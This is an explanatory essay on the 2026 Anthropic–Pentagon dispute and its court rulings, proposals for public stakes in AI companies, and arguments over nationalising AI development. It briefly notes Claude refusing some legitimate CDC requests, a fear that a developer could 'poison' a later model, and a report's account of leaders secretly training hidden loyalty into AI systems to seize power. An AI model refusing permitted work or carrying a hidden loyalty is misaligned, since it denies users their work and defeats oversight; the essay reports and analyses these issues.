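Michael had written a four-page risk analysis the day before. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

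The contract was worth $100 million a year for two years, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that, as AllMind notes, Anthropic announced in February. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures, some of them afraid of being associated with it. Most of the pressure came from the government's influence over other companies, which the government would not have used if it had merely stopped buying Claude.

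### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled against most of them permanently on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. She cited the language of the announcements and Michael's complaints about the press. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his wider boycott.

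By then the department's lawyers had dropped the argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, since nobody disputed that the company had no access to models running on military systems. They now argued that it might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin found no evidence that it would, and noted that the department tests each new model before using it. The department had also skipped legally required steps. It recorded no analysis of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations.

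Her ruling still allowed the department to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another company. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the FASCSA designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes much of the difference to the wording of the two laws.

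| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which conduct counts | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation, even without bad intent |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic's criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
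| Fair procedure | No notice or hearing beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some requests from government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

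The factual disagreement is partly about whether the department can find a trained refusal before it deploys a model. If it can, it can reject that model and needs no designation. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to check the way one checks hardware. They have a point, since frontier developers can't guarantee how their own models will behave in every situation. But that limit also applies to models from companies that accepted the department's terms, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic alone was a risk.

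*US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal Lin's ruling. The government's earlier appeal against her March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after that decision, reports no further action in the California case and advises contractors to treat the FASCSA designation as binding. Anthropic's August victory therefore freed it from the wider boycott but did not restore its access to the department's systems.

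The Washington ruling could affect other suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, Congress passed FASCSA to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not with a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product in mind. In *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, Lyskawa (2026) suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The trade association CCIA also objects to the uncertainty for contractors, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

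### Who should decide what the military may do

Hegseth's argument was about democracy as well as security. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a use of AI, but neither can vote out Amodei. If every supplier added its own moral limits, commanders would have to fight under many different company policies. Michael also claimed that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either restriction. If that is accurate, it is the department's best evidence that the company wanted a say in operations.

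Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Refusing to sell something for a given purpose is much weaker than a veto, because the buyer can still buy from another supplier. Lin said in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

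That answer is convincing while other suppliers exist. It would be less convincing if one company had a model far better than any other, because its refusal would then determine what the military could do. The department might also struggle to avoid Claude, which contractors had built into many of their own products. But it could have dealt with that through ordinary procurement rules, and its written analysis of the risk didn't mention the problem.

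The argument for deferring to elected government also has a limit, because "lawful use" means whatever the law permits today, and much surveillance law is older than the technology. Congress could settle the matter by regulating autonomous weapons and the bulk analysis of Americans' data. Until it does, the decision is left to an unelected company and an executive branch that wants the capability. Anthropic's position is easier to defend as a refusal to take part than as a substitute for legislation.

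### What authority the Super Intelligence Force has

On 4 October 2026, days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the force's other members as Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

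The force coordinates federal agencies' work and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. The deadline would fall around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The force will also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authority. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups.

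None of this gives the force the power to license models, inspect companies or block releases. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* likewise describes it as a coordinating body rather than a conventional regulator. A president cannot create such powers by announcement, since they must come from Congress or the Constitution.

Its members do have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies for deceptive or anticompetitive conduct, and Michael helps decide which AI the military uses. A developer that displeased one member might get less favorable treatment from the others too. This influence is hard to challenge in court because each agency can give its own reason for acting.

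### Whether a trust helps against the state

Anthropic's board could not lawfully have ignored the export order of June 2026, no matter who had elected its directors. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the trustees could at most have supported directors who challenged him in court.

A trust can matter more when a company is free to refuse the department's terms, as Anthropic was in February. The measures against Anthropic worried some of its investors, and a board that answered only to investors might have accepted the terms to protect billions of dollars in revenue. Directors of a public benefit corporation have firmer legal grounds to refuse, and trustees can keep directors who are willing to do so on the board.

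There is no public evidence that the trustees influenced this decision, and the refusal came from Amodei, who led the negotiations. The founders' convictions explain the outcome at least as well as the trust does. The trust would have faced a harder test if Amodei had wanted to sign and the trustees had objected.

OpenAI's conduct is another reason for doubt. Although a nonprofit controls it, the company reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its place there, so the department still got a frontier model. OpenAI said the agreement had safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Whichever was right, having an outside body with a mission did not determine how a company would respond to the same customer.

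The Washington ruling may make trustees' work harder. If training a model to refuse dangerous tasks can count as manipulation, trustees who press for stronger safeguards could increase the company's risk of exclusion from defence work, which would give managers a new commercial argument against the safeguards.

The courts were Anthropic's main protection, and companies without a trust can use them too. Anthropic also had enough money to keep operating while it waited for a ruling. The government's measures were in effect for almost four weeks before Lin blocked them, and a smaller company that depended on defence contractors might have given in by then.

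## Proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies

The US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 without owning any shares in the company. Some politicians and AI executives now want the public to own shares in AI companies, usually through a government fund. They hope to give ordinary people part of the profits if these companies become enormously valuable, and a say in what the companies do, though a stake may achieve only one of these aims.

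### What each kind of stake provides

| Kind of stake | Share of profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting stock | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Votes, which may or may not be enough to elect a director |
| Non-voting stock | The same | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| Warrant | A gain if the share price rises far enough | None until the holder buys the shares |
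| Right to appoint directors | None | A voice on the board, or control if it covers most seats |
| Golden share | Usually none | A veto over the decisions it names |

A warrant is a right to buy stock later at a fixed price. If a government can buy a million shares at $20 and the price rises to $50, it gains $30 million. If the price stays below $20, the government lets the warrant lapse.

The Trump administration has tried several kinds of public shareholding. It owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported by CBS News. The government received warrants for 5% of the mining company Lithium Americas in return for deferring loan payments. These may bring it money but carry no votes for now. Its golden share in U.S. Steel pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

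### Sanders's plan to take half of the largest companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much larger plan in a New York Times article in June 2026. He argued that the public has a claim on AI's proceeds because companies trained their models on the public's work "without acknowledgment, without compensation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026).

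The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or the largest AI models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work.

Each company would pay the tax by issuing new stock to a public fund until the fund held half of the company's stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor who had owned 10% of it would own 5%. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the bill would override the board and stockholder votes that companies normally need to issue stock.

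The company would lose no cash, but it would have to give the fund more stock whenever it sold shares or paid employees in shares. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion. The new investors get about 9% of it, and the fund gets enough free stock to stay at 50%. The earlier private owners fall from 50% to about 41%, whereas they would have kept about 45% if the fund had shared the dilution. Frontier developers raise money often, so their owners would face this extra dilution repeatedly. A company that underpaid the tax would have to raise the fund's share to 60%, an outright majority.

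A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not hold a stake in an AI company, and could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission. Anthropic's trustees have no such waiting period, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, moved into the company's management. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

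An early account, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, described "equal board representation". The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its stock allows. In a company with one vote per share, that could be the whole board, because half the votes wins an election if some other stockholders don't vote. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so at other stockholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

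Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but one clause makes the bill less useful for this. The commission could not use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. If it pushed for the same three-month pause at OpenAI and Anthropic, stockholders could argue that it had broken this rule. The commission could more safely slow one company at a time, but that company's competitors could then overtake it.

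Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that an annual payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, because 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the payout would require cash, which stock produces only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells. Some of the chipmakers the bill covers are very profitable, but OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report relayed in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

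If the companies paid no dividends, the commission would have to sell about 5% of its stock every year to make the payments, which would shrink its 50% stake to about 30% in ten years. The bill doesn't require it to sell, but if it kept every share to preserve its votes, it would have no money to distribute.

### Smaller stakes in OpenAI and Intel

AI companies have encouraged the idea of a public fund. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 to give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

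At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would distribute about $3.1 billion, or $9 per American. Contributions from other companies would raise the payment, but it would remain far below Sanders's $1,000.

The stake would also give the government very little control, because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints all of the company's directors. Unless the government negotiated a board seat or a veto as well, it would profit from OpenAI's models without having a vote on their release.

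Donald Trump has said that a government stake in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how much stock it wanted or what it would do with the shares. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred to put the stock in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put it into "Trump accounts" for American children. Bessent's plan could spread the profits widely, but it would give the public a say in how the companies are run only if someone voted the children's shares together.

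The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the best guide to what the Trump administration accepts in practice. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10% of the company for up to $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had expected to receive as grants.

Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special information rights. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on stockholder matters, with limited exceptions, so its votes strengthen the directors against other investors and don't give the public an independent say. The government also received a five-year warrant for another 5% of the stock at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories,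 because a sale could dilute its other stockholders.

The government can influence a company's leadership without owning any of its stock. In November 2026, Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, but CBS News calls the White House's role in his return instrumental.

### After the November 2026 elections

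Sanders's bill still faces obstacles, even though Democrats won control of Congress in November. It had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Fortune. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so unless this one passes within weeks, he will have to introduce it again in 2027. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

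The talks about an OpenAI stake have produced no announced agreement. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* referred to them in late November but mentioned no result. Trump was then considering a stake in Nvidia and said it was "probably not too late", though he worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

Trump did not ask Congress to approve his earlier deals, so the new majority may find it easier to investigate government stakes than to create a fund. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, expects it to investigate them. Some Democrats have already asked for documents about the government's investments in three mining companies, and want to know whether those investments affect permits or other regulatory decisions.

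### What half of Anthropic's voting stock would buy

If a public fund bought half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would get 24.95% of the general vote, half of the 49.9% held by that class. The founders would keep 50.1% through their Class F share, and the trust would still fill four of the seven board seats through its Class T share.

| Decision | What the fund could do |
|---|---|
| The trust's four board seats | Nothing |
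| The other three board seats | Vote, but lose to the founders |
| Releasing a model or dismissing the chief executive | Nothing, because the board and management decide |
| A merger | Vote, but neither force it nor block it against the founders |
| A charter change that would harm Class A in particular | Block it, because the change needs a majority of that class |
| A vote on which the founders are deadlocked | Probably decide it |

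When its members deadlock, the founders' company usually splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A. If 70% of the other Class A shares voted, the fund would cast about 59% of that class's votes and decide the result. The fund would also have the same rights as any other large stockholder to inspect records and sue.

This limited influence would cost about $560 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before the listing. That estimate assumes that a quarter of Anthropic's shares are the non-voting Class N, which would make half of Class A 37.5% of the company. Even if the fund bought all of Class A, it would hold only 49.9% of the general vote, so it still could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

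Sanders's bill would work differently, because it takes half of a company's stock "by class of interest". Read literally, it would make Anthropic issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share and give both to the fund. If the two Class F shares split the 50.1% equally, the general vote would look like this:

fund: 25.05% + 24.95% = 50%

founders' company: 25.05%

other Class A holders: 24.95%

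The fund could then block any merger or charter change. It would also usually win the three board seats outside the trust's control. Even if the founders and 70% of the other Class A shares voted against its candidates, they would have about 42.5% of all possible votes, compared with the fund's 50%.

The trust would lose much of its power. It and the fund would each hold one of the two Class T shares, so neither could elect or remove any of the trust's four directors without the other's agreement. Delaware directors normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a disagreement would leave the existing directors in place. The bill might therefore weaken the people who can already restrain Anthropic's management. On the same reading, OpenAI's nonprofit would have to share its right to appoint directors with the fund.

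### The public's claim on AI

The bill calls AI a "public resource" because its value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports that DeHaven rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds invest revenue from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled. People all over the world wrote the material that AI companies used, but the bill would pay only Americans. It would also tax makers of chips and robots that may never have trained a model on anyone's writing.

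Even if the public has a claim on AI companies because of their training data, that claim supports sharing profits more than sharing control. A songwriter whose work helped train a model might deserve royalties, but that is not a reason to give her a vote on when the company releases its next model. A better argument for public control is that the decision could put her out of work or in danger, whether or not the model was trained on her songs.

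Supporters can add that elected politicians would choose the commission, whereas nobody outside the company elected Anthropic's founders or trustees. A public stake might also encourage people to follow what the fund does, since they would receive a yearly payment from it. Politicians in Alaska argue constantly about the size of the dividend there, which gives some support for this but also suggests that voters may care more about their payments than about how the fund votes on AI safety.

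Critics fear that politicians would use a stake to shape what the models say. They include David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order applied to the government's own purchases, but an administration that controlled a company's board could impose its standard on the model everyone else uses.

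If officials had controlled most of Anthropic's directors during its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, they could have had the board drop the company's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those directors could also have refused to sue.

Sanders's bill offers some protection against this, because the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections since 2020, so a future president might be able to dismiss commissioners at will. Private owners can also impose their politics on a model, and voters cannot dismiss them.

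### When the regulator owns shares

DeHaven's main objection applies to any government stake, even a small one. He argues that the government cannot remain neutral toward AI companies if it owns part of them, because it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Suppose regulators want to delay a class of models for safety reasons and expect the delay to reduce AI share prices by 10%. The government would lose about $6 billion if it held 5% of OpenAI. If it held Sanders's $7 trillion fund, it would lose $700 billion, the annual payment would fall by about $100 per person, and officials would have to explain the reduction to voters.

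The government already has a stake in these companies through corporate tax, which takes 21% of their taxable profits, but every profitable company pays that tax at the same rate. If the government also owned part of OpenAI and none of a new competitor, it would gain more when customers chose OpenAI, and so have a reason to favour it. Altman's suggestion that all the leading companies contribute would reduce favouritism among them, but they would still have an advantage over companies outside the scheme.

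A stake could also make investors expect the government to rescue a failing company. Sanders told AP that the public is "not going to lose any money" even if AI shares collapse, because the fund would have paid nothing for its stock. But families and public services could come to depend on the fund's payments, and Congress would then be under pressure to keep the companies in business. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but a later Congress could spend other federal money or change the law.

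Analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that the bill would drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. The bill addresses the first concern by continuing to tax many companies that move overseas but keep mostly the same owners or are still run from the United States. However, founders could still start new companies in London or Toronto.

### A passive fund

S. Yash Kalash, who believes that nationalisation of AI has already begun, favours a compromise in which the public owns stock through a passive, ring-fenced fund. A passive fund takes profits without trying to direct the companies, and ring-fencing keeps its managers separate from the officials who regulate the companies or buy their products.

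Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares would suit such a fund. The fund could also limit its stake in any one company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24.

This design makes it harder for a president to use the fund's shares to change how a model answers questions. It does less to reduce the government's conflict of interest, because Congress would still know that strict rules could reduce the payments. A small fund that invested in many industries would lessen that problem, since a fall in AI shares would matter less to it. But the public would receive less of the profit from AI. The fund would have no vote on releases, so the public would still need laws and regulators to stop a dangerous model.

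## Proposals to nationalise AI companies or merge them into a national project

Supporters of nationalisation want the state to own or manage the country's most advanced AI work. This would give the state power over model releases, which a passive fund lacks. Supporters have proposed three designs.

| Design | What happens to existing companies | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase or seizure | The state becomes their owner | An act of Congress and compensation for the owners |
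| Consortium | They keep their owners but pool staff, chips and research under government direction | Contracts and money from Congress, perhaps backed by compulsory orders |
| New state laboratory | They carry on, unless Congress forbids it | Money from Congress |

### Buying or seizing the companies

Buying Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would cost the federal government $2.75 trillion, about two-fifths of what it spends in a year. Congress would have to approve the money, because the Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend without an appropriation. About a quarter of OpenAI's price would go to the nonprofit that controls it.

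The government could not simply buy control of either company, because Anthropic's founders and trust could keep their special shares and OpenAI's nonprofit can refuse a sale. Congress could overcome these obstacles by authorising eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent.

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for such a taking. Courts usually set it at market value, what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. They ignore price changes caused by the government's own plan, so the government could not pay less because its plan had frightened investors. Anthropic's special shares would be harder to value because they carry control but no claim on profits and have no market price. The government could take over before compensation was settled, since owners can sue for it afterwards.

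Congress has done something similar with failing railways. After several in the north-east went bankrupt in the early 1970s, it passed a law that moved much of their network into Conrail, a new government-backed company. The old owners fought over compensation for years. The government sold Conrail to the public in 1987.

A president who tried to nationalise AI companies without Congress would face a Supreme Court precedent against such seizures. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the court ruled 6–3 that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress is silent,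 and weakest against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

A president who seized OpenAI would probably be in a weak legal position too. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed presidents to requisition property for defence, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A 1948 law still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order, but only for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot for the general public would not qualify, although a version built for the military might.

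Even if an AI company won in court, the ruling might come too late. The Supreme Court ruled almost eight weeks after Truman's order, and the steel companies got their mills back. In that time, officials in charge of an AI company could copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no judge could be certain that they had returned every copy.

### Pooling the companies' work or starting a new laboratory

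A consortium could begin with ordinary contracts. Competitors that pool their research risk breaking antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Directors of a public benefit corporation also have more freedom than most to accept a deal, because they need not seek the highest price. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, though OpenAI would decide whether a government project met that description.

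The government might also compel companies to join. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts and control the supply of computing power. If it reserved enough chips for its own project, nobody else in the country could train a frontier model, even though ownership of the companies would not change. But the act lets the president control the general distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in a less disruptive way. A company could challenge those findings in court, but judges tend to defer to presidents on defence needs.

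A new state laboratory would raise the fewest legal problems, because the government would not take anything from anyone. Congress could fund it through the Energy Department, which already has 17 national laboratories. But unless Congress also barred private companies from training frontier models, the laboratory would compete with them rather than replace them.

### Who predicts nationalisation and who wants it

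"IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known prediction of a national project. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think literal nationalisation would be needed. In this scenario, the companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

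Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting the project, but he also advocates it, calling it the only sane option. His reason is that he expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to decide wars. By late November 2026 the government had a voluntary accord with AI companies and a task force to study the subject, but it had not merged the companies into one project. His deadline has not passed, though little of what he described has begun.

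In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national AGI programme its top recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in MeriTalk). The commission wanted the government to fund leading companies through long-term contracts, so its plan was closer to a consortium than to a state takeover. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) said that all the commissioners approved the report, and saw this as evidence of a bipartisan consensus on China. The commissioners aimed to beat China and did not present the programme as a way to slow AI down.

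Some later advocates have almost the opposite motive. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) consider AGI a fanciful goal and want the state to provide useful AI as a public service. They would split each company in two, with national laboratories developing the models and regulated public utilities running the data centres. Congress would oversee the work, and the models could be open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data.

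Schneier and Sanders's plan depends on the companies failing in the stock market, which would make them far cheaper to acquire but has not happened. They also argue that the best models are nearly interchangeable and that competitors give away models only a few months behind them. If so, the government could spend much less by running a free model instead of buying a company. They answer that the companies' scientists and engineers are valuable, but they would also cut those employees' pay to civil service levels. Kalash objects more generally to making taxpayers the buyer of last resort after private investors have taken the earlier gains.

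In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. He points out that the public cannot see inside the companies, and that some of their own researchers think AI could kill everyone. He also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic. Under it, he writes, regulators could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission for smaller harms, but the threshold is for blocking a model in advance, and victims of smaller harms could still sue.

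Industry leaders have discussed nationalisation without calling for it. Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, had warned that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum. Karp thought companies were inviting it by blaming layoffs on AI. David Sacks spoke out against nationalisation the same week, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

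### Protection against theft

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model, and he doubts any private company can withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal them. He expects protection against such an effort to require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical defence of data centres, with help from US intelligence agencies.

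Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to centralise AI development, accepts that one project would probably be harder to rob. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources. A simple calculation shows why both effects matter. Suppose that three companies each have a chance p of losing a frontier model to thieves in a given year, and that the three risks are independent. The chance that at least one model gets out is

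1 − (1 − p)³

At p = 10%, that is about 27%, so a single project would reduce the overall danger only if its own risk stayed below that level. Better security might lower its risk to 5%, but a much larger spying effort could raise it.

Forethought expects centralisation to protect better against criminal groups and small states, which might give up if security improved, than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require them to pay for it. Aschenbrenner's argument supports heavy state involvement in security, but it establishes the need for a single project only if the state cannot protect more than one.

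### Ending the race at home

A merged project would remove the fear that a domestic competitor will release a model first. Forethought agrees but expects the benefit to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project can still compete for chips and promotion, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research, and a monopoly would lack those reasons.

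A national project might worsen the race with China. If the United States pooled its chips and moved further ahead, it would have more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own companies in response, or try harder to steal American work. A large government project could also move slowly and produce fewer new ideas, which would shrink the American lead.

Adam Thierer's main objection, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, is the loss of new ideas. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas under state ownership officials would choose the winners. This is a strong objection to the commission's plan, because a monopoly that innovates slowly is a poor way to win a race. It is much weaker against people who want AI to develop more slowly, since they might welcome the delay as long as China slowed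 down too.

### The power to pause

If OpenAI stops training a model for three months, Anthropic can continue, and an agreement between them to stop together might break antitrust law. The head of a single national project could halt all frontier training in the country with one order. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders having to decide whether to delay a training run because safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights. He is confident that start-ups would handle this worse than a government, but not that a government would handle it well.

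Officials who have the power to pause may not use it. They would find it politically difficult to stop a project that Congress had funded to beat China, even with a large lead. The advisory commission's emphasis on "racing" suggests that the project's managers might be told to prioritise speed. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about military uses, not the speed of training, but it gives little reason to assume that the executive branch would be more cautious than AI companies.

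The government can also stop a model without owning the company, as it did with its export order of June 2026. Congress could authorise a regulator to halt releases or training for safety reasons at every company at once. Nationalisation would still have an advantage if decisions had to change from week to week, because managers can act on early doubts that would not yet justify a formal order.

### Concentrated power

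Supporters and opponents of nationalisation both claim to be preventing dictatorship. Aschenbrenner argues that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and that democracies have good reason to put elected leaders in charge of their armies. Courts, laws and military traditions have restrained those leaders for centuries. He thinks company boards have a much weaker record, and says AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

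Forethought argues that a merger would remove several checks on abuse. It would eliminate the competing companies and many of the outside experts able to recognise misconduct. The public would probably get less access to advanced AI, because the project would have no competitor to keep up with. The project would also work much more closely with the White House. Congress could write rules against abuse, but the people in charge might ignore them once they had a monopoly, whereas a company that has to compete for customers can't escape that pressure as easily.

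*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how such a seizure of power could work. A leader who wants to take over a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials. If AI systems can do their work, the leader needs far fewer people. He could order the systems to obey him personally, have someone secretly train that loyalty into them, or keep the best systems for planning and hacking to himself. Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among democracy's protections. An AI system that replaced those generals would refuse only if its designers had built it to, and in a single project the leader might appoint the designers.

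A private company's chief executive could also plant a hidden loyalty in its models, and a company far ahead of its competitors would have much of the power that critics fear in a state project. Several companies with similar models could detect or resist an attempt by one of them to abuse that power, but this protection would be weak if they all sold to the same government and feared losing its business.

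Legislative oversight is the usual reply to fears about a state project. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the project's leading officials. Congress could also release the budget in stages, place its own technical staff inside the project and require the models to refuse illegal orders. Those staff would need authority to inspect the training data and models directly, because legislators who relied on briefings from the project's managers would be as dependent on insiders as Anthropic's trustees are.

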